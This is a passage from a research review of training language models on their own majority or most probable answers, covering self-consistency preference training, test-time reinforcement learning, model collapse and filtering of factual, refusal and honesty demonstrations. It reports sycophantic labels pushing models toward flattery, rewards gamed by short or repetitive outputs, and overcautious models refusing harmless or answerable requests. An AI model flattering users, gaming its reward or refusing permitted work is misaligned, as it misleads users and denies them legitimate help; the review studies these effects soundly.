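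The experiments are small and their results are mixed. A 0.6-billion-parameter judge gave higher probability to deceptive mathematics solutions than to honest ones, but it ranked the honest ones higher when it scored how well several solutions to related problems fitted together. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 problems to make them more coherent. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46%. Later revisions therefore made the answers worse in many runs, and knowing when to stop would have required an answer key.

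### Values and conduct

Nearly all of the reassuring evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder tests for methods that label data without supervision. It tests a method related to ICM that needs less compute, and several methods that read a model's internal activations. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. In another test, the methods were about as confident in their labels for political value statements as in those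 for mathematics. None of these methods counts resampled answers, so the results show which features influence a model's judgement but do not directly measure how a consistency filter would behave.

This paragraph is an inference from the mathematics experiments. Suppose a model wrongly confirms that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. If it made an arithmetic slip, the error is specific to that prompt and will probably cancel against errors on other prompts. If it agreed because the user proposed 8, the same tendency affects every prompt where a user states an opinion, and each sycophantic pseudo-label pushes the model in the same direction. Sycophancy would then act like the length rule. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worst where misconceptions are widely shared, though they measured only mathematics.

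Labels with a low error rate could also misdirect training. Suppose 10% of the labels are sycophantic, with errors of the same typical length as the true gradients and four times as aligned. The formula for the floor gives a misdirection of $0.1 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.2$ in any large batch. The cosine with the true update would still be 0.98, but the sideways part would be a fifth as long as the true update. It would recur at every step, and nearly all of it could push the model toward flattery.

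## Does training on the model's most repeated answers improve it, and for how long?

Researchers have trained models on their own majority answers using imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. All three raised accuracy on mathematics problems, sometimes nearly as much as training on true labels did. But with reinforcement learning on majority votes, which recomputes the labels at every step, the gains disappeared when training ran for long enough. A consistency filter usually labels its data once, so only some of these results apply to it.

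### Imitating the majority answer

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They used PaLM-540B, the Google model on which Wang and colleagues had tried voting a few months earlier. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, kept every solution that ended in the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for 10,000 steps. They set no minimum share of votes for the majority answer, but consistent answers still carried more weight, because a question with 30 votes for its majority answer supplied 30 solutions and one with five votes supplied five.

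| Test | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (arithmetic about a text) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one text implies another) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, a single answer after training was almost as accurate as a majority vote had been before. Sharpening alone would explain this, since a model that always gives its majority answer scores the same with one sample as with 32. But the vote improved too, and single answers on OpenBookQA and ANLI-A3 beat the old vote, so training must also have turned some wrong majorities into right ones. Accuracy also rose on six test sets outside the training data, though by only 1 to 3 points on the three that least resembled it.

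Most of the gain depended on the written reasoning. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on bare answers, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K reached only 61.6%.

The method relied on larger majorities being right more often, as they were on the GSM8K training questions. Wrong majorities tended to be small, so they added few solutions to the training set. UL2, a weaker, openly available model that solved only 5.4% of GSM8K, gained much less. It improved by 0.7 points, and lost half a point on one of the inference tests.

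### Preferring the most repeated answer to the least repeated

Imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added such examples by building preference pairs from votes. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem. If the answers split 5–2–1, they used a response with the five-vote answer as the chosen one and the response with the one-vote answer as the rejected one. They dropped a problem if its most common answer had less than half the votes.

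Let $V(y)$ be the number of sampled responses that share $y$'s final answer, $k$ the number of samples, and $\Delta(y)$ the gain in log-probability relative to the reference model, as in the DPO formula. The loss for a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+)-\Delta(y^-)]\big) - \frac{\alpha\,w}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}$$

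The first term is the DPO loss. The second raises the probability of the chosen response, which DPO alone does not guarantee, and is divided by the response's length $|y^+|$. Both terms are multiplied by the weight $w$, which is 0.5 for the 5–2–1 split and 0 for a tie. After one round, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 61.0% on GSM8K, compared with 58.5% when every pair counted equally.

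Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for two rounds. For the second round, they drew new votes from the improved model and added model-written problems. The table compares single-answer accuracy after two rounds of each method.

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Imitating majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
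| Pairs ranked by votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs ranked by true answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Selecting training answers by vote worked almost as well as using the true answers. However, the researchers chose the vote threshold and the stopping point by checking accuracy on several hundred labelled problems. The logic-grid puzzles had no such labelled set, so the researchers reused the number of epochs (passes through the data) that had worked best on MATH. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the much larger Llama-3 70B, but the training data included the test puzzles without their solutions.

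In the same experiment, Prasad and colleagues made a rare direct comparison of filter thresholds by training on MATH for one round with four different minimum shares.

| Minimum share for the majority | Pairs kept | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected responses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
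| 0.7 | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

The strictest filter produced the best labels and a model barely better than the untrained one. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs were too few and too alike. Another possible reason is the one behind difficulty filtering, that a model has little left to learn from problems it already answers consistently. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, tested this with an answer key, so label errors could not affect the result. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to measure its accuracy on each. Preference training only on problems that the model solved more than 87.5% of the time did clearly worse than training on all problems. Training only on problems it solved between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time did 0.2 points better than training on all of them. (Part of the penalty for easy problems may be mechanical,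 because a problem with eight right answers out of eight yields no pair.)

Further rounds helped little. The share of samples that gave the majority answer grew each round, but a third round added less than a point of single-answer accuracy on either mathematics test. The accuracy of an eight-sample vote on MATH had already fallen in the second round, from 25.7% to 24.6%. Imitation did worse when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 8B. After two rounds, the vote's accuracy on MATH was 22.6%, down from 24.6% before any training.

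### Rewarding agreement at every step

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without using the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question and took the majority answer. They then updated the model on 32 of those responses, rewarding those that matched the majority answer, and took a new vote at every training step.

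The gains were large. Single-answer accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, close to a run that used the test's true answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. There were exceptions, such as the Qwen model's drop from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

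Some of this improvement probably came from tidier output rather than better mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 26% to 71% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072. On the hardest level, it improved from 22% to 39%.

Training worked on AIME even though only 37% of the initial majority answers were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a lucky hit, where a wrong response correctly gets no reward because it differs from the wrong majority answer. Suppose the right answer is 6, and ten samples give 8 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The most common answer is 8, so three responses are wrongly rewarded. The other seven get 0, as they would with an answer key, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME, 92% of the initial rewards were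 correct.

Lucky hits require many possible wrong answers. With only two options, as in many judgements about conduct, a wrong majority inverts every reward: the responses in the minority are right and earn 0, and those in the majority are wrong and earn 1. (The cancellation of wrong votes across prompts is a separate effect.)

The trained models also score higher than majority votes from the original models. In a study by He and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.1% with single answers after training, while a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored 50.8% on the same competition problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute such gains to the constant relabelling, because the majority answers become more accurate as the model improves.

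### Why a repeated answer becomes a certain one

He and colleagues give a short derivation of what the majority reward does to a single prompt. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the model near a reference model. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1:

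$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

With a majority reward, $r$ is 1 for every response that gives the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Responses with the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, and the others stay as they were. If the majority answer began with a total probability of $p$, the total after rescaling, $Z(x)$, is $p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p$, and the majority answer's new probability is

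$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. A majority answer with probability 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become 4.08, a probability of 0.80. A second round, with the new model as the reference, raises the probability to 0.92. The formula is the same whether or not the answer is right, so a wrong answer that leads the vote at 0.40 rises to 0.64 and then 0.83. These figures are upper limits, because a real training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum.

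The moving reference is what makes the effect compound. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model and the label didn't change, the optimum would remain at 0.80 in the first example, however long training ran. He and colleagues instead treat each round's model as the reference for the next, and prove a convergence theorem under two assumptions:

1. The majority answer to the prompt is the same in every round.
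2. Each update moves the majority answer's probability at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way to the optimum.

The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1. Once it is close to 1, each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most about $1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every update reaches the optimum. Responses that give the majority answer keep the same relative probabilities as in the original model, so the reasoning can still vary.

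*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proposition that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the harmful case as a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and so gets more votes each round.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% after 50 steps. When a model trains on many prompts in a large batch, however, updates from other prompts can change which answer leads. The first assumption also rules out any correction of a wrong majority, but Wilson and colleagues saw corrections on problems outside the training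 set, and test-time reinforcement learning surpassed the accuracy of its original majority votes. The theorem therefore describes the effect of a prompt's own label on that prompt well, but it poorly predicts the early stages of training on many prompts.

He et al. tested a related reward, the average log-probability of a response, by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 steps. In 22 runs, the model's most probable solution stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, the solution changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

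Training on a wrong answer to one problem could still improve the model's answers to others. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two had also turned right when the model trained on them directly, so the model may already have been close to answering them correctly.

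### Rise and collapse

At full scale, He and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. For a while, training with the majority reward matched or beat training on true labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark scores fell.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had found the same pattern: accuracy on unseen tests roughly doubled and then collapsed, while training on true labels kept improving accuracy slowly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a collapsed model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 846 steps on science questions. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum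 speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed, so it received the full reward.

The convergence theorem does not predict this. Zero was surely not the original majority answer to a question about sucrose, so the majority must have changed during training. Sharpening the model toward each prompt's original majority answer would have made it overconfident but left many answers right. Recomputing the labels allowed a worse result, because any answer counts as correct once all of the samples give it.

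He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and the model declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. It collapsed sooner with more samples per prompt, within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with eight. Estimating the majority answer more accurately evidently doesn't help if that answer is itself drifting.

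Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. One possible reason is that the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the formula is $e^{200}$ at that value, so the penalty puts practically no limit on how far a single round can move the model.

Other measures of confidence failed in other ways. The table covers five rewards, each with its own tuned settings.

| Reward | How training went wrong |
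|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty (how far each next-token distribution is from uniform) | Slow decline, after smaller gains |
| Total probability of the response | Ever shorter answers |
| Average log-probability of the response | Repetitive text |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |

The answers are short because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding a response with words that are easy to predict. Selecting data by log-probability instead of resampling is likely to introduce the same two biases, even without reinforcement learning.

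### Small datasets, and a test for collapse

Small training sets avoided the collapse. He and colleagues ran 600 steps on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, even though the model went through the set of 32 problems 600 times and the largest set little more than once. The researchers think the model memorises a few answers when the set is small, without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512.

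They then chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong. The votes became unanimous and stayed wrong, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks went up. "No collapse" here means that performance on other problems held up, which is less reassuring if the training prompts themselves matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues also saw wrong answers become entrenched in their run on 30 AIME problems. Alignment datasets often have thousands of prompts, which is in the range where training on recomputed votes collapsed.

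Models differ in how long they can train this way before collapsing. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions kept over 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family, though none of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

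He and colleagues turned these differences into a measure called the model collapse step, the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct because nearly all samples agree on wrong answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on true labels. The collapse step predicted that gain better than the usual method, which compares a model's success rate with one attempt and with 256. With settings that hasten the collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the whole test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have.

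The paper says the measure needs no true labels, but it defines a correct reward by comparing each reward with the one an answer key would give. A developer without a key would need a substitute signal, such as the point where every vote becomes unanimous. The measure might also help decide whether a model's agreement with itself is worth filtering on, but the evidence so far comes from seven models and only from mathematics.

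### Labelling once

Fixing the labels before training prevents the model from collapsing into a constant answer. If the fixed label for the sucrose question is 68.4 grams, a model that answers 0 gets no credit, even if all its samples agree.

Fixed labels do not prevent sharpening. Huang and colleagues sampled solutions from the original model and kept those with the majority answer. A model that fitted this sample perfectly would have the distribution that the theorem gives as its limit. One round of imitation, if run until the fit is perfect, can therefore sharpen a model as much as endless rounds of reinforcement learning. PaLM stopped well short of that limit, since its majority votes on GSM8K were still almost nine points more accurate than its single answers.

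Training hard enough on fixed labels can also ruin a model. He and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority rewards once, and used them to make 1,024 updates, one prompt at a time. The model's answers to each prompt became completely consistent, but it scored zero on all three benchmarks. The setting was deliberately extreme, and updating on one prompt at a time had also caused collapse within 20 steps when the labels were fresh. Huang and colleagues' model improved after ten times as many updates on fixed labels, but they trained it by imitation in batches of 32.

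The results of Huang and colleagues and the first-round results of Prasad and colleagues therefore apply most directly to a single pass of training. The larger gains from test-time reinforcement learning may depend on collecting new votes from the updated model. Wilson and colleagues found such votes more useful than the original model's.

Under the formula with $\beta = 1$, a single pass can raise a majority answer at 0.90 only to 0.96, while one at 0.38 can rise to 0.62, the largest increase possible. A strict threshold therefore keeps the prompts on which training changes the model least. This limits both the damage from wrong labels and the benefit from right ones, which is consistent with the poor result at a threshold of 0.7.

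Running the filter again after training brings back the problem of moving labels. The model's answers now agree more often, whether or not they are more often correct, so a fixed threshold lets more prompts through. For the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. They could check this choice against labelled problems, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that a small labelled set reliably showed when to stop training. Such a set is easy to obtain in mathematics, but for honesty or harmlessness, people would have to judge the responses.

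## Should demonstrations be chosen because the model already reproduces them?

When a person or another model wrote the response, the consistency score measures how often the model in training produces that response, or an equivalent one, on its own. A low score may mean that the response is bad, or that it contains something the model has yet to learn, which is usually the reason for training on it. These explanations are easiest to separate for factual questions, because researchers can take the answers from a database and rule out most bad labels.

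### Sorting facts by how often the model produces them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the common worry that training a model on new facts teaches it to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. They took short questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted the questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer them.

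1. Write ten prompts for each question, each opening with four randomly chosen examples of the same type, such as "Where is X located?"
2. For each prompt, record the greedy answer and 16 random samples at temperature 0.5. This gives 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones.
3. Compare all 170 answers with the database and assign a category.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
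| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

Varying the examples matters because greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Even 160 samples will all be wrong about 20% of the time if the model's true rate of answering correctly is 1%. Still, the Unknown label was reliable. Whichever category Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on, it later answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly.

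They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained either until accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, or for 50 epochs, by which time the model had memorised everything. The test questions covered other facts, so answering them required knowledge acquired before fine-tuning.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs they did real damage, which grew with their share of the data. A linear fit summarises the pattern:

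$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned to answer. Learning an Unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known fact raised it. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the training set, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

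Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates their setting and interprets the harm as forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) supports this reading, reporting that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly lowered accuracy on people the model had learned about earlier, and that mixing the old facts back in only partly prevented this. If forgetting is the cause, a developer might protect the old facts instead of removing the new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reduced hallucination this way, by adding a few known examples late in training.

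### Why the most reliable facts were not the best ones to train on

If training on Unknown facts is harmful, the obvious filter is to keep only HighlyKnown ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this filter by training on each category alone, using the same number of examples from each.

| Training facts | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, early stop |
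|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalled only some of the time, gave the best overall result. Training only on HighlyKnown facts, which it never got wrong, was worse than using no filter, even after 50 epochs, when the unfiltered mix had already hurt performance. Most of the gap came from facts that the model recalled unreliably. Practice on such facts seems to have taught it to recall others like them, while practice on HighlyKnown facts did not.

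Removing demonstrations the model never reproduced helped when training ran long, but keeping only those it always reproduced did not. Prasad and colleagues also found that their strictest threshold failed, but it shrank their dataset, whereas every training set here was the same size.

Unknown facts can be relabeled instead of dropped. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset that was half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on it answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Relabeling also prevented the loss of accuracy in long training. A filter that discards Unknown questions can't use them to teach the model to say "I don't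 know". All of these results come from one model and from answers a few words long.

### Choosing among responses to one prompt

No model will reproduce a long response word for word, so methods for longer demonstrations tend to use log-probability. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced a simple one called GRAPE. It collects several responses to each instruction, from existing datasets or from other models, and scores each with the base model before any fine-tuning. It then trains on the most probable response:

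$$y_i^* = \arg\max_{y \in R_i} \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_0(y \mid x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the set of candidate responses to instruction $x_i$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\pi_0$ is the base model.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues gathered 1.03 million responses to about 350,000 instructions from the training data of two open projects, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. They used GRAPE to keep one response per instruction and compared this with training on all 1.58 million available examples, 4.5 times as many. GRAPE scored higher on average across several benchmarks, by 2.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.0 for Mistral 7B and 6.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. It also scored 2.4 to 3.9 points higher than training on a random response to each of the same instructions, which is a cleaner comparison because only the choice of response differs. Picking the least probable response seems to have been worst or close to it, 5.2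 to 6.4 points behind GRAPE (the paper's table labels this row "Highest", apparently by mistake).

Zenn and Geiping found that log-probability is a weak guide to which of several answers to one prompt is correct. GRAPE does not rely on it to judge correctness. In an earlier test on mathematics, code and logic, Zhang and colleagues removed wrong responses before scoring. In the test on Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 data, they used curated data and only the winning responses from preference pairs. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) explicitly separates correctness from scoring. Every candidate already has the right final answer, and the score is used only to predict which one will teach the model best.

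Choosing among responses to each prompt is safer than filtering out prompts, because the training set still covers every situation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts call for behavior the model shows in only 2% of its samples. A filter that drops any demonstration the model reproduces in fewer than half its samples will almost certainly remove all 50. GRAPE keeps all 50 prompts and, for each one, picks the available response the model is most likely to produce.

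This protection disappears if the candidates differ in behavior. If the pool for a dangerous request contains one refusal and one compliant answer, the rule may well select the compliant answer, because the model already tends to comply. An outside check therefore has to remove unacceptable responses before the rule uses the model's probabilities to select from the rest.

The most probable response is also not always the best one. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) took several solutions to each mathematics problem, written by two stronger models, and trained models on either the most or the least probable one. After one epoch, the probable solutions gave better results on almost every test. This was still true after five epochs for models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, but the improbable solutions then gave better results on six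 of ten tests for a 7-billion-parameter model and on nine of ten for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Training on improbable solutions raised the two larger models' average scores across the ten tests by only 1 to 1.5 points, and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by more than 6. Dang and colleagues also reported the best of 20 checkpoints on each test, which makes small gaps less trustworthy. Even so, probable responses have the advantage when training lasts a single epoch, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, so GRAPE's gains might shrink with longer training.

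They also warn against taking the idea to an extreme. When they trained base models on responses sampled from a fine-tuned copy of the same model, average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset, which they attribute to a loss of variety.

Since the best response differs from model to model, each new model needs its own scoring pass. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses log-probabilities saved from the model that wrote the responses to avoid this. The writing model's rankings agreed most with the new model's when both came from the same family, and least when the new model was a small Gemma model from another family.

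### What is left in questions the model always gets right

*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight samples, though it will have got some of these right by luck. Imitating its own correct solutions raised the model's accuracy on long sums from 10.6% to 19.4%, but raised its accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.3 points.

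To get more out of these questions, Hiss and colleagues ranked the correct solutions to each one. One ranking put first the solutions with the lowest average entropy per token, meaning those the model wrote with least hesitation. Another used the model's own judgement of which of two solutions was better. They trained either with DPO on the best and worst solutions, or with a loss that uses the whole ranking:

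$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{q_a < q_b} \frac{\max(0,\ \ell_a - \ell_b)}{1 + e^{-(q_b - q_a)}}$$

Here $q$ is a solution's quality score, $\ell$ is its average log-probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ranking term. The first term trains the model to imitate the top solution. The sum runs over every pair in which solution $a$ ranks below solution $b$. It penalises the model for giving $a$ more probability than $b$, and the penalty grows with the gap in quality.

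On long sums, the whole-ranking loss with the entropy ranking reached 29.3%. On GSM8K, where accuracy before training was 67.8%, the results depended heavily on the source of the ranking.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Whole-ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own judgement | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| Low entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| A larger model's judgement | 75.5% | 70.3% |

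The model's own judgements correlated slightly negatively (−0.2) with the larger model's, so the whole-ranking loss strongly reinforced poor judgements. For an instruction-tuned version of the model, the larger model's ranking raised the score by only 0.1 points, and the entropy ranking lowered it by more than 2. Questions with perfect scores can still be useful, mainly for a base model, but most of the extra signal came from comparing responses. On GSM8K, the best judgements came from an outside model.

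### Conduct the model does not yet show

Developers often write alignment demonstrations because the model behaves badly. If a model usually complies with dangerous requests, a refusal will have a low reproduction score but may be the most valuable example in the dataset. This is the main objection to applying the results on facts to alignment. A model that has never learned a fact, such as where Benedict is, cannot work it out from the question, but it may be able to refuse a request even if it rarely does.

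A demonstration can also be improbable for two separate reasons. If $c$ is the kind of conduct that response $y$ shows, such as refusing, then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log P(c \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

The first term reflects how often the model behaves this way, and the second reflects how predictable the exact response is when it does. Suppose a model refuses a request 2% of the time, and a 100-token refusal has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, or −50 in total. The rarity of refusing accounts for only −3.9 of that, so a log-probability filter would mostly measure how predictable the wording is. A resampling score that groups responses by conduct would measure only how often the model refuses, and would give this refusal 0.02 however natural its phrasing.

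An experiment on refusals suggests that unfamiliar wording causes much of the harm. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave safe responses to 38% of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples from each of three safety datasets, using either the original text or the model's own rewording of it. If a rewording was too long or included commentary on the task, they used the original.

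| Dataset | Safe responses: original, reworded | Reasoning accuracy: original, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5%, 96.3% | 18.5%, 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4%, 98.1% | 40.7%, 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4%, 98.4% | 21.1%, 42.3% |

Reasoning accuracy before training was 57.8%. Rewording kept nearly all of the new behavior and, on two of the datasets, recovered more than half of the lost reasoning ability. A filter that kept only refusals the model already gave most of the time would probably have removed most of this data.

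Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to raise the share of safe responses to between 88% and 98%, which suggests that the models could already refuse. But those models answered only 30% to 52% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a few demonstrations of a rare behavior can also teach a model to overuse it.

The score also depends on how the model is prompted. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, but it refused only 9% of them. To make demonstrations, they added an instruction to refuse and kept a response if a separate classifier confirmed the refusal. With one attempt per prompt, this failed on 19.88% of about 40,000 prompts. The usual recipe would have dropped these prompts, which may be the hardest cases. Retries with stronger instructions left only 0.20% without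 a refusal. They do not claim that the fuller dataset trains a better model, so it is still unclear how useful the recovered prompts are.

On honesty, the closest test is *Stick to What You Know*, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026). They split human-written responses into separate claims, asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote each response without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

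The filter made the model more accurate and much more cautious. When asked for 500 short biographies, a model trained on the original responses declined 4 times, and 36% of its claims had support in Wikipedia. A model trained on the filtered responses declined 252 times, and 56% of its claims had support. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, the filtered model declined more of the unanswerable ones but also wrongly refused more of the answerable ones. It also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

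A filter that needed less compute, which removed claims to which the model assigned a low probability, raised the share of supported claims in the biographies to 45% while losing almost none of them. Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while holding the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. With only known claims, 52% of the model's statements were supported, compared with 39% when half or none were known. Making half the claims known apparently helped little, although the responses with no known claims were also shorter.

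These results support removing facts that the model cannot recall from the training data, but they do not show that demonstrations of behaviour it does not yet exhibit should be removed too. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained one model on refusal demonstrations it already reproduced and another on an equal number that it did not. For character traits such as candour or warmth, the search found no tests at all of selecting demonstrations by reproduction score.

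## Do preference pairs that the model labels consistently train it better?

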